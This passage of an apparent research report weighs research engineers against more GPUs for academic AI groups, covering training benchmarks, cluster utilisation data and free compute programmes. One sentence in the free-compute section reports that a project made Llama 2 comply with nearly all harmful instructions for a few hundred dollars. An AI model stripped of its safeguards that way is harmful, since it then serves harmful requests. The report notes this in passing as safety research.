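Tuning also made some runs possible for the first time. Khandelwal and colleagues looked at 20 multi-GPU setups, each pairing a Pythia model with a type of GPU. Nine needed too much memory to run with default settings, but all 20 could run after tuning. Many of those nine would still take too long to be practical without more compute. Pythia-6.9B would take 7,157 days, or nearly 20 years, on two RTX 3090s, which are desktop cards. On four GPUs, the typical academic's share, none of the nine would finish within 30 days. The quickest, a 2.8-billion-parameter model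 on four H100s (the newest data-centre GPU at the time), would take 31.

The team also estimated training times from the manufacturers' specifications, but runs with default settings took six times as long. A professor who based a grant application on such estimates would ask for far too little GPU time.

### Tuning, buying or hiring

The table shows training times for Pythia-1B on different machines. Prices are from September 2024. The price of the RTX 3090 machine is the sum of the part prices quoted in the paper.

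| Machine | Price | Days, default settings | Days, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | Cannot run | 30 |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 45 | 16 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 41 | 18 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 23 | 8 |
| 8 A100s | $160,000 | 21 | 9 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 12 | 4 |

Four A100s with tuned software train the model faster than eight without it, so a group that tuned its software would not need to spend $75,000 to double its hardware. With tuned software, the cheapest machine in the table trains the model faster than four untuned A100s, which cost four times as much.

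The saving on a single run is much smaller. Tuning saves 23 days on four GPUs, or about 2,200 GPU-hours. If the $85,000 machine lasts five years and is always busy, 23 days of its time cost about $1,070. GPUs on shared clusters often stand idle, which raises the cost of each hour used. For a group that rents at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the saving is about $4,400. That price is realistic for A100s, since Amazon's five-year rate works out to $1.86. H100s cost more. Simon Willison, a software developer, mentions a price of about $24 an hour for a machine with eight of them, or $3 per GPU.

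Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026), a job advertisement for an initiative that studies the safety and inner workings of large models, lists a salary of $125,000 to $140,000. The midpoint is about $2,550 a week before benefits, so $3,000 is a reasonable estimate of what an engineer costs per week. On a machine the university owns, one tuned run of Pythia-1B therefore pays for about two days of an engineer's time. At rental prices, it pays for about a week and a half.

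A group that trains models all year gains far more. Tuning lets four A100s do 2.3 times as much work, and renting enough GPU-hours to match that gain would cost about $90,000 a year. If an engineer can do this tuning in a month, a month's pay is very well spent. But a full-time engineer costs around $156,000 a year, enough to buy an eight-A100 machine annually, so tuning alone cannot justify the post. Princeton evidently wants more than tuning, since the duties include helping with experiments, maintaining and documenting shared software, and working with cluster staff when GPUs have problems.

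Tuning could pay off even for the hypothetical small group with a compute bill of $10,000 a year. It cuts the cost of a default Pythia-1B run by 56%, which would save $5,600 of that bill, enough to cover nearly two engineer-weeks. But this holds only if the group spends its GPU-hours on pre-training and nobody has already switched on the obvious techniques. A competent doctoral student may well have installed FlashAttention already, which would leave less for an engineer to save.

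### Who should do the tuning

The experiment partly supports the claim, because software work replaced a large amount of hardware. But it doesn't follow that each group needs its own engineer, since Khandelwal and colleagues published their search as a free tool. A user names the model and the GPUs, waits about two hours, and gets a file of training settings. On four GPUs the search uses about eight GPU-hours, which cost $16 at the same rental price. Once the settings for a common model are public, other groups can use them without running the search.

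A public index of research software lists 20 saved changes to the tool's code, all by Apoorv Khandelwal, a doctoral student. He may have been filling in for a missing engineer, but his work shows that a student can do the job and get a paper out of it. Students have less reason to keep a tool working after the paper is out. The indexed version requires release 4.42.3 of Transformers, a library for running and training language models. Transformers has since moved to version 5, so the tool needs an update before it can work with models that only the new version supports. One engineer could make that update for every group that uses the tool.

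Library developers can go further and make good settings the default. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the Transformers library now defaults to an optimised form of attention that picks the fastest available version on NVIDIA GPUs. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* reports that the library also uses packaged custom kernels automatically where the hardware and software allow. Users still have to turn on compilation themselves, although Hugging Face's *torch.compile* shows that this takes a single setting. SBERT's *Training Arguments*, the settings page of a library that builds on Transformers, still has compilation, activation checkpointing and the automatic choice of batch size off by default. Because some defaults have improved, the average gain from tuning is probably below 4.3-fold today, but only a repeat of the benchmark would show by how much.

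### What deeper engineering can add

Khandelwal and colleagues wanted to know how fast an academic could exactly repeat someone else's training run, so they left out every technique that might change the resulting model, such as a different optimiser or lower-precision arithmetic, or that needs extensive new code for each model. They also used only one machine at a time. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of what a skilled engineer could achieve with more freedom.

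Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used that freedom in *Puro-2B*. At Tsinghua University, they trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch on RTX 5090s, a newer desktop card, using 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Pythia-1B. The GPU time cost about $6,900, and the model came close to the test scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a commercial model. The team adapted an existing training system to the desktop cards and did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers, which the RTX 5090 handles quickly. They also changed the optimiser, the choice of training data and its order, and these changes are at least as much research as engineering.

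This is impressive, but it doesn't show that a group with four GPUs mainly lacks an engineer. The $6,900 covers only the final run, not the preliminary experiments or the work of the paper's 11 authors, and would pay an engineer for little more than two weeks. The team also had far more hardware than most academics, starting with 24 GPUs and expanding to 96 with help from an investment firm. The same 22,514 GPU-hours would take about 235 days on four such cards. Because Luo and colleagues released the code, data and settings, other groups can start from their work instead of hiring somebody to redo it.

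New hardware keeps creating work of this kind. *LLMQ* (2025) presents training code written for desktop GPUs, in which 8-bit arithmetic makes training about 50% faster for large enough models. For small models, other overheads cancel much of the gain. Default settings may come to include techniques from 2024 while newer ones still require people who can write such code.

University hardware seems to change more slowly. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes A100s as the backbone of the country's university clusters, and many institutions prefer machines with four GPUs, as in the Pythia-1B example. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) finds that the GPUs reported in language-processing papers became more powerful between 2020 and 2025, mainly because researchers used newer models and medium-sized groups of GPUs.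 Newer GPUs give a research group more speed without an engineer, but in the table above, tuning four A100s helped more than replacing them with untuned H100s.

### How much carries over to alignment research

Few alignment projects involve pre-training a model. Only 17% of respondents to the Brown survey pre-trained models, even ones below a billion parameters. 57% used GPUs to analyse models, which presumably includes interpretability work.

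The benchmark is most relevant to alignment groups that study how training produces a behaviour. Suppose a group wants to know whether removing certain texts from the training data stops a model from learning to deceive. The group has to train one version with the texts and one without, so downloading a finished model is not enough. On four A100s, two runs of Pythia-1B take 82 days with default settings. Tuned settings allow four runs in that time, so the group can train each version twice and check whether a difference between them is due to chance.

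Interpretability work on finished models gains less from better software. A student looking for the source of refusals in a 70-billion-parameter model only runs it forwards, so there are no gradients or optimiser states to shard and no reason to recalculate activations. Splitting the parameters across GPUs still helps the model fit. Compilation and custom kernels could speed up the runs, but they work partly by merging operations and not storing some intermediate results, which the student may want to record or replace. FlashAttention, for example, does not store the full table of how strongly each token attends to the others, so a student who wants to study that table has to use the slower method.

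Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further, is much more common in universities than pre-training. The same techniques apply, but the runs are short. If a run takes eight hours on four GPUs and these techniques make it 2.3 times faster, they save 18 GPU-hours, worth $36. A group would need more than 80 such runs to cover the cost of one engineer-week.

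## What usage records from university clusters show

A cluster is a set of linked computers that many users share through a scheduler, a program that queues their jobs and assigns GPUs to them. Usage records from university clusters show a great deal of idle GPU time, often while other users wait in the queue. Idle GPUs can be a sign of an engineering shortage, but they have other causes too, so the total idle time is weak evidence of a shortage until those causes are separated.

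### Four measures of use

The simplest measure is the allocation rate, the share of a cluster's GPU-hours that the scheduler has assigned to jobs, whether or not the jobs use the GPUs. Device utilisation is the share of assigned time in which the GPU is doing work. Many clusters also record how much of the GPU's memory a job fills. The strictest measure is the arithmetic a job performs as a share of the most the GPU could do. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a job performing 94 trillion a second is running at 30% of peak speed. Cluster records rarely include this measure, since the operator would have to know how many operations each program needs.

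Boston University (2026) publishes enough to combine the first two measures for its Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences. From July to September 2026, jobs reserved 60% of the faculty's GPU capacity, or 49,437 GPU-hours. The GPUs were busy for 26,601 of those hours, which is 54%. The busy share of total capacity is therefore

0.60 × 0.54 ≈ 0.32

or about 32%. Total capacity works out at roughly 82,400 GPU-hours, equivalent to 37 GPUs running day and night. Nobody reserved 33,000 of those hours, and jobs held another 22,800 without using them.

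An engineer can reduce the time that jobs hold GPUs without using them. Unreserved GPU hours are harder to interpret. They may only reflect the summer holidays, or a group may have left some of them unused because nobody could get the code for its experiments to work. The second case would be an engineering shortage, but it could not be identified from usage records.

The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page, for another shared cluster, reports that the scheduler had assigned 77.7% of available GPU-hours in the year to date, or 73.5% of installed capacity once downtime is included. Both figures are higher than Boston's 60%, but they cover only reservations. The university says its scheduler records which jobs had a GPU, not whether the GPU was busy, and that it hasn't yet installed the software to measure this. If Chicago's jobs kept their GPUs as busy as Boston's, about 40% of installed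 capacity would be busy, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

Device utilisation also has problems. Most centres read it from nvidia-smi, a standard NVIDIA tool that counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), Sheinberg, Gupta and Li showed that a job using just one of an A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculations, can register as 100% utilisation. They instead used an NVIDIA reading of the share of multiprocessors that are active.

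GPU utilisation, even when high, does not measure output. In *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (2024), Gao, He and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, raised the batch size of a language-model training job from 32 to 768. The job finished 4.9 times as fast, but average GPU utilisation rose only from 55% to 59%. The GPUs finished their part much sooner, so steps that do not use them, such as saving the model, took up a larger share of the run.

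### Low use and long queues

Several studies have measured GPU use directly. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored a research cluster at Princeton. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepShare*, profiled a university-run cluster before designing a new scheduler. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, studied a large academic cluster for AI research. Weakley, Michael and colleagues, in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, analysed 295,470 jobs at Indiana University. For comparison, Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads*, analysed 118,276 jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national centre.

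| Study | Cluster and period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 GPUs, ten days in autumn 2024 | Average share of calculating units active, whole cluster | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues | 219 GPUs, one week | Average compute utilisation, whole cluster | 19.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | 756 GPUs, February to March 2026 | Share of job time with activity above a low threshold, jobs of two hours or more | 61% |
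| Weakley and colleagues | Two systems, July 2020 to March 2023 | Average share of job time with any GPU activity, every job counted equally | 11% |
| Sencan and colleagues | 6,144 GPUs, July 2024 | Share of jobs that reached at least 75% utilisation at some point | 63% |

The results range from 11% to 63% largely because they measure different things. Indiana's 11% gives a one-minute test the same weight as a job that ran for days. More than half of the jobs there (53%) never used the GPU they had asked for, and the rest averaged 26%. Jobs that never use their GPU are common, but they waste little GPU time. At Princeton, about 18% of jobs never used their GPU, but most of these lasted less than a minute, and together they took up only 2.8% of reserved GPU time. On Perlmutter, 14% of jobs never used their GPUs, but they took up only 3% of the machine's time.

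Perlmutter's 63% errs in the other direction because it records each job's peak, so a job that worked its GPU hard for ten seconds and then left it idle for an hour would count. Sencan and colleagues also measured how steadily each GPU worked during a job and how evenly the job spread its work over its GPUs. Most jobs scored well, with larger differences between GPUs in the same machine than between machines. However, a GPU that idles throughout a job also counts as perfectly steady. The scores are also relative to the most uneven jobs in the data, so a few extreme cases would make all the others look balanced.

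The cluster that Lei and colleagues studied most resembles what an alignment group would use, because its users train AI models, run them on batches of data and keep them loaded to answer requests. (At Princeton, chemistry and chemical engineering used 61% of the GPU time and computer science 5%.) In jobs of at least two hours, no program was loaded on the GPU for 24% of the time, for example while the job downloaded a model. For another 15%, a program was loaded but showed almost no activity for five seconds or more. The remaining 61% counts as active, but a GPU only had to exceed 5% on one of several activity readings, or move data quickly, to qualify.

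Researchers can be short of compute even when GPUs sit idle. While Princeton's cluster ran at 29%, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. On the cluster that Wang and colleagues profiled, short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than most of them took to run.

The two-day wait is a serious obstacle for interpretability work on large models. A student whose 70-billion-parameter model needs several GPUs has to join the slow queue even when the cluster is lightly used. Users requested a single GPU for 95% of the Princeton jobs. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that users may find it hard to split their work across GPUs, or may want to avoid the wait. Like the choice of a small model, a single-GPU request could reflect a shortage of engineering or of compute.

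### What goes wrong inside a job

Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on why jobs use GPUs poorly. They randomly sampled 400 completed jobs with an average GPU utilisation of 50% or less from all the jobs that developers submitted to an internal Microsoft platform over ten days in August 2021. Two researchers independently read each job's code and logs. They found 706 problems and sorted them into 15 categories. The table gives the four most common and two others that matter for research groups.

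| Cause | Share of problems | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow copying of data from main memory to the GPU | 27.9% | Change one or two data-loading settings |
| Batch size too small | 25.6% | Increase it until memory is nearly full |
| GPU waits while the job saves the model | 16.4% | Save in the background |
| GPUs exchange data too often | 7.1% | Exchange less often, or compress the data |
| Ordinary processors prepare the data during the job | 4.0% | Prepare it beforehand, or on the GPU |
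| A person is working interactively | 2.1% | Move such work to a separate service |

These figures are shares of problems, and some problems slow training much more than others. On two test jobs, fixing the most common problem made training only 2% to 15% faster, while larger batches made it 3.4 and 4.9 times as fast. Researchers can't always increase the batch size, though, because doing so changes the training run. Someone who wants to repeat another group's experiment exactly may have to keep the original batch size.

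Gao and colleagues concluded that 85% of the problems "could be fixed with a small number of code/script modifications". They found the problems by hand, matching code to logs and sometimes asking the job's owner. They think a code-checking tool could catch many types of problem but did not measure how many. *Underutilization in Research GPU Clusters* (2026), by Kaczmarski, Narębski and Przymus, incorrectly cites the study as showing that about 85% of inefficiencies match identifiable static patterns, which a tool could detect by reading the code without running it.

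A group does not need an engineer to fix a problem that a free tool can detect. A problem that takes an expert to find but only one line to fix is a good reason to borrow an engineer for a day or two. Neither kind of problem does much to justify a permanent post.

These jobs belonged to developers in Microsoft's research and product teams, and the platform had its own engineers. If GPUs can sit idle there because of badly chosen settings, idle GPUs at a university don't by themselves prove that it has too few software professionals. Users may not check whether their GPUs are idle, or may not care much about GPU time that somebody else pays for.

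The Warsaw study supports the idea that users often do not monitor their GPU use. Kaczmarski and colleagues examined logs from Eden, a cluster at Warsaw University of Technology, and found several users whose long jobs repeatedly stayed below 40% utilisation. They interviewed the two who agreed and used the interviews to write a 41-item questionnaire. They sent it to 50 active users and received 33 valid replies. Only 29% of respondents often monitored their GPU use, and 47% did so rarely or never. Many assumed that the scheduler took care of efficiency, and 88% said they would change their settings if told of waste.

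These percentages are rough because they come from 33 respondents at one university, and people who say they would change a setting may not do so. Still, most of these users apparently lacked information, which is much cheaper to provide than an engineer. Of the respondents, 82% said they would value training materials and 76% thought dashboards useful.

At Indiana, Weakley and colleagues found no correlation between how many jobs a user had run and how well those jobs used the GPU, so practice alone may not be enough to improve GPU use. Software that the university's staff had installed had a higher median utilisation than software that users had installed themselves. This may be the closest the cluster records come to direct evidence for professional support, but staff probably install mature, popular packages, which would use GPUs well regardless of who installed them. The Indiana team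 says it is "very hard to say" how much low use comes from poor code and how much from the nature of the work.

### Idle time that a group's engineer could not remove

Wang and colleagues blame "rigid resource-management policies" for most of the idle time on their cluster. The operator had divided the cluster into 12 parts, each with a fixed monthly quota. Users submitted most jobs between 10 a.m. and noon and between 2 and 6 p.m. They used up their group's quota and had to queue, and much of the capacity then sat idle until the next busy period. Wang and colleagues' new scheduler lends out unused quotas and lets compatible jobs share a GPU. In simulations based on real job records, it raised average utilisation to 71% and cut queueing delays by 46% compared with the best similar scheduler. On a real 16-GPU test system, jobs finished 34% sooner on average.

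Sheinberg and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis, though they were evaluating their own product. About 80% of the Princeton users' estimates of how long a job would take were off by more than a factor of two, so the scheduler was planning with bad information. A third of jobs hit their time limit, but some users intended this, for example because their jobs save progress and can resume. Sheinberg and colleagues argue that better scheduling and GPU sharing would recover much of the idle capacity without any changes to users' programs. Building such a scheduler is engineering work, but the cluster's operators would have to do it, since an engineer employed by one research group has no power over quotas.

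Uneven demand also lowers the average. Indiana had more users, and more jobs that never used their GPUs, around the start of semesters, probably because new students were learning the system. Conference deadlines presumably cause peaks in AI research too. A group that keeps its GPUs fully busy for the eight weeks before its deadlines and uses 20% of them for the rest of the year averages 32%, the same as Boston, but has no GPU time to spare in those eight weeks. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) puts expected average use below 30% where each doctoral student has a separate machine, because students train intensively and then stop between experiments. Sharing machines evens out use only if students are busy at different times, and a common deadline makes them busy at the same time.

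Interactive work leaves GPUs idle even when nothing is wrong. A student doing activation patching loads a model, runs a test for half a minute, studies the result and decides what to change. Forty runs in a four-hour session keep the GPUs busy for 20 minutes, or 8% of the time. Releasing them between runs would mean reloading the model each time and perhaps queueing again. Four idle GPUs cost $8 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier, and if that is less than the value of an hour of the student's time, as it probably is, it makes sense to keep them.

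Interactive work accounted for only 2% of the problems Gao and colleagues studied, but this must understate its importance in universities, because the sample came from a platform built for long training jobs and left out jobs that users had stopped themselves, which is how many interactive sessions end. Lei and colleagues found that academic jobs which kept a model loaded to answer requests used 48% of their energy while nearly idle, compared with 6% for training jobs. An engineer can reduce this waste, for instance by saving the activations once so that the student can analyse them without a GPU. Sharing one loaded model among many users also helps.

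Some safety evaluations leave a different kind of gap in GPU use. A group may generate thousands of answers with one model and then have people or an outside model grade them while its GPUs sit idle. UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*, a University of Florida help page, advises users to split such work into a chain of jobs so that only the generating step holds a GPU. Setting this up takes some skill, and a group might reasonably hand it to an engineer, but it takes a few days at most and the group can reuse the result.

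### What monitoring and support have achieved

Many universities now deal with idle GPUs automatically. Northeastern University emails a user after 15 minutes of low GPU use and cancels the job after an hour, so a student doing activation patching could lose a loaded model during a lunch break. The University of Virginia had long queues and unused GPUs at the same time, according to UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* (2025). It started sending warnings in August 2025 and ending jobs in September, but only after several hours at zero use and two emails. Its interactive partition is exempt, and users with good reasons can ask for an exception.

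Princeton University's *Job Defense Shield* warns users about many kinds of waste and can cancel jobs that leave their GPUs idle. Replying to one of its emails opens a support request, which helps staff reach the users who need them. In a sample report for one week in February 2025, a single user accounted for 308 of the 441 idle GPU-hours listed, so one conversation with that user could have prevented most of the waste. Harvard FASRC's *Job Defense Shield* page describes weekly emails from the same tool, and a conference listing by Open OnDemand (2025) says that tens of institutions use Jobstats, the monitoring platform behind it. The University of Massachusetts' *Unity computing center* describes about 1,400 GPUs as "often underutilized" and plans a similar approach, with an automated search for usage patterns to guide its outreach to users.

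Evidence of what these measures achieve is scarce. UFIT Research Computing, which ends jobs after an hour of zero GPU use, says this has helped shorten queues and improve throughput, but gives no figures. It also reports that some users ran fake workloads to keep their GPUs from looking idle, and it now suspends accounts for this. Such workloads raise measured utilisation but waste more electricity than leaving the GPUs idle.

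At Indiana, utilisation rose noticeably in the second half of 2022. Weakley and colleagues mention education by the centre's staff, users' own experience and a change in the mix of jobs as possible reasons. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell which of these caused the rise.

NVIDIA reports that the share of GPU time lost to idle jobs on its own research clusters fell from about 5.5% to 1%. It counted a job as idle after an hour without GPU activity. To reduce the waste, the company built dashboards, a service that ends idle jobs, and a tool that detects badly configured ones. It also worked directly with the teams whose jobs wasted the most GPU time. The results do not separate the staff's contribution from the software's. NVIDIA sells GPUs and uses the same article to promote its monitoring software, but an improvement of this size is plausible because hour-long idle periods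 are easy to detect.

The main limitation is that NVIDIA reduced only a small part of the waste. It says that jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently are more common than jobs that leave them idle, and that fixing the inefficient ones requires work on the applications. Princeton's records suggest the same, since completely idle jobs took up 2.8% of reserved GPU time there, and cancelling them all would hardly have changed the overall 29%. Princeton had released Jobstats the year before the measurements, so monitoring evidently doesn't ensure that a cluster is fully used, though utilisation might have been even lower without it.

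Whether recovering the rest would pay for an engineer again depends mostly on scale. The 34 research groups in Boston's figures reserved GPUs at an annual rate of about 5,800 hours each, close to the figure for the small group imagined earlier. Eliminating all the idle time in an average group's jobs would save about 2,700 GPU-hours a year, worth $5,400 at $2 each, or less than two weeks of an engineer's pay. An engineer shared by all 34 groups would have to eliminate 85% of their idle time to cover a cost of $156,000 a year. This assumes that somebody would use the recovered hours, which is doubtful when 40% of the capacity goes unreserved.

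The calculation is very different for a cluster of 756 GPUs like the one Lei and colleagues studied. One per cent of its annual capacity is about 66,000 GPU-hours, or $132,000 at the same price. Most of its GPUs are cheaper models, but even at a third of that price, an engineer would need to recover only about 3.5% of capacity to cover their cost, provided other users were waiting for it.

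## What happened when academics were given free computing time

If a lack of compute limits academic groups, they would be expected to use free computing time and produce more research with it. Two programmes partly test this. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, runs a cluster for safety researchers, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot gave researchers across the United States access to government and company computers. Both attracted many users, but it is hard to tell how much research the free computing time added.

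### A cluster for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety opened its cluster in February 2023. The cluster has 256 A100s and, according to the Center's *Compute Cluster* page, a dedicated team that supports users. The users include professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. This evidence comes from safety researchers, unlike most of the surveys and usage records discussed so far.

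*AISN #28* (2023), a year-end newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that by November 2023 about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. In the Center's *AISN #45* (2024), the totals had risen to about 350 researchers and 109 papers, with more than 4,000 citations. Running day and night, 256 GPUs would have supplied 4.1 million GPU-hours in those 22 months, or nearly 38,000 per paper. At the $2 rental price assumed earlier, each paper's share would be worth about $75,000, enough to pay for 25 weeks of an engineer's time. Actual use per paper must have been lower, since no cluster is always busy, but neither newsletter reported how busy the GPUs were or how many groups had applied.

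Demand for free computing time seems to have exceeded supply. The Center for AI Safety's form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, mentions limited capacity, gives priority to professors and is now closed. The only outsiders who can still apply are safety researchers with grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that offers engineers' time as well as compute. The Center may have run short of GPUs, but it may equally have run short of staff to support more users.

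In the Center's 2023 user survey, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said the cluster had sped up their work significantly. The Center did not say how many labs replied, and labs that want to keep using a free cluster have a reason to praise it. Some of the 70% might also have done a smaller version of the same study without the cluster, as many respondents to the Georgetown survey did when they lacked compute.

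It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the hardware. The Center for AI Safety describes large models as expensive to run and "often cumbersome to implement", and it provides both GPUs and a support team to address these problems. A lab whose students had spent weeks maintaining their own server would have gained from the move even without extra GPU-hours.

### The national pilot

The NAIRR Pilot was much broader. NSF launched it with other federal agencies in January 2024, and more than 25 private partners took part, according to NSF. GovExec (2026) reported that they included NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft.

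Applicants needed a research project or course with an AI component and had to belong to an eligible organisation based in the US, according to guidance from the NAIRR Pilot (2025). They wrote a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assessed. Groups that applied by the 15th of a month could expect a decision by the end of that month, and awards lasted twelve months, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so alignment groups were among the intended users. But much of the work had little to do with alignment. The projects featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include a model that identifies agricultural pests and a system for planning cancer treatment.

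The programme grew quickly from the 35 projects in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NAIRR Pilot slides from about spring 2025 list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, an approval rate of just under 60%, though some requests may still have been under review. By September 2026 the Pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk, or about 900 teams including educators.

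The applications reflect real demand for compute, but they are weak evidence of which input research groups need most. The Pilot offered free compute in return for three pages of writing, so a professor who would have preferred an engineer would still have applied.

The Pilot provided a modest amount of compute for a national programme. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimates that the participating machines together matched about 5,000 H100s, but that AI projects could use them for only about 3.3 million GPU or node hours (a node is one machine, often with several GPUs). CSET converts this to 3.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, similar to the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ that the Center for AI Safety's cluster could perform in a year at full speed. Shared equally among 350 projects, 3.3 million hours would be about 9,400 each, worth about $19,000 or six weeks of an engineer's pay. The Pilot may have added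 machines after CSET made its estimate.

The slides also report that 80% of the partners' resources were in use, so a fifth were apparently unused, even though some applicants received none. One possible reason is that some of the hardware was unfamiliar. CSET counted six specialised AI systems among the resources, and researchers often have to adapt their software to use such machines.

The Pilot also provided technical support along with computing time. Smith (2024) reported in *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* that NSF was paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center to provide IT support to groups using NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, one of the Pilot's resources. According to Bruch (2026), the same centre will lead the operations centre for NAIRR's permanent successor, for which NSF has awarded $35 million over five years. The operations centre's duties include training and supporting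 users.

### Researchers who did not apply

Application numbers do not include researchers who never applied. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises a workshop where AI researchers and research-computing experts discussed why academics make little use of shared national machines. Many AI researchers did not know what was available, and most had been unwilling to learn how to use it. Moving a group's software from its own server to a national machine takes considerable effort, and many groups did not think it worthwhile.

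Some of the obstacles came from how computing time was allocated, not from software. AI researchers work to frequent conference deadlines, and a machine with a shared queue may not be free when they need it. Applicants for computing time also have to describe what their experiments will involve, which is hard to predict in exploratory research. An engineer could help researchers move to a new machine but could not change the queue or the application requirements.

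Participants also described graduate students handling machine failures, upgrading software libraries and doing other routine maintenance on their groups' clusters. Gil and Jha think computing centres or research engineers could do this work better. This fits the claim well, because the students were doing engineering work instead of research. But the workshop also concluded that national investment in AI research resources had been insufficient, and its participants stood to benefit from more engineering staff and more compute. Their accounts are informed impressions and don't include a count of how many groups had each problem.

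Use of national machines is also uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These universities do more research, so this doesn't show that others were shut out. Still, Gil and Jha report that smaller institutions usually lack the experience and coaching needed to use national machines.

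### Papers produced and papers added

Counting the papers written with a free resource can overstate or understate what the resource added. Suppose a lab writes four papers on a free cluster, but would otherwise have written three, using smaller models and some rented GPUs. The programme can list four papers, but it added only one, plus whatever the larger models contributed to the other three. The count can also be too low if moving the lab's biggest project to the free cluster frees its own GPUs for other papers, which the programme will never list.

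The added value varies a lot across the Center's list of supported work. One project showed that a few hundred dollars is enough to make Meta's Llama 2 model comply with nearly all harmful instructions. The researchers could presumably have paid for the final experiment themselves, though perhaps not for all the trial runs before it. The list also includes the Center's own research and a method for detecting Android malware.

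A better test would compare groups that narrowly won an award with groups that narrowly missed one. If reviewers score proposals out of ten and approve those with at least seven, a group with 7.1 is probably about as good as one with 6.9. Any later difference in their research should come mostly from the award. The comparison has to cover everything the groups publish, including papers that did not use the free hours.

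Such a study would need a lot of groups. Imagine 40 on each side of the line, which publish three papers each over two years on average, with a standard deviation of two. The standard error of the difference is

2 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.45 papers

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference were about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 1.25 papers, or a gain of about 40%. It would probably miss a much smaller gain. Rejected groups may also find GPUs elsewhere, in which case a small difference would show that the programme added little, not that compute is unimportant.

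NSF planned to evaluate the Pilot in the 2026 financial year, using interviews, document review and descriptive analyses. The evaluation was to cover either the Pilot's lessons or its early outcomes in one priority area, such as trustworthy AI. These methods can show how teams used their awards, but not what they would have done without them.

Even a comparison with rejected applicants would not show whether engineers or GPUs matter more, because the winners also got technical help. A year of the Center's cluster would cost about $4.5 million at the assumed rental price, enough to employ 29 engineers at $156,000 each, but nobody knows whether those engineers would have added more papers than the GPUs did. To find out, a funder would have to offer some groups GPU-hours and others engineering time of the same value, preferably assigning the groups at random.

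### GPUs and citations

Without such an experiment, the available studies compare papers that used many GPUs with papers that used few. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found 5,889 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. They used a language model to extract GPU details from the papers and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

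The median accepted paper used four GPUs and had five authors. Institutions with more GPUs had only slightly more citations per paper, though the relationship was stronger for total computing speed, which accounts for the type of GPU. Hao and colleagues also looked at 613 rejected or withdrawn submissions to one conference, ICLR. On average, these used fewer GPUs and had fewer authors than the accepted papers, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

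The data are thin, as only about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs the researchers had used. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the first author's own figure for 140 papers, and 46% of those first authors reported using more GPUs than their paper indicated. Some had not counted experiments that were cut from the final version. Hao and colleagues still conclude that more GPUs do not inherently lead to more impact and that greater GPU power makes publication at top conferences more likely, but an observational study cannot establish either claim.

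Only 1.5% of the papers presented toolkits or infrastructure. Engineering-heavy work is therefore rare, as we would expect if the claim were true, but researchers may avoid it because conferences give them more credit for new methods.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper with enough detail, the researchers calculated GPU capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest reported setup by the peak speed of each GPU. They estimated how citations varied with GPU capability among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, adjusting for year, conference, topic, team size and number of organisations. The table shows the difference in citations associated with a tenfold increase in GPU capability.

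| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic in the same year | 3.5 percentiles higher |
| Citation rank on a broader measure of the field | 1.3 percentiles higher, not statistically significant |
| Chance of being among the 10% most cited | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Expected number of citations | 61% higher |

On the main measure, moving from four A100s to 40 is associated with a rise from, for example, the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. The 61% is much larger because a few papers receive a huge number of citations and pull up the average. Each year, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability had 84% to 90% of the total capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

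The researchers put some weight on the finding that GPU capability explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. This is less informative than it looks, because citations depend on so many things that an input can raise them reliably and still explain little of the variation.

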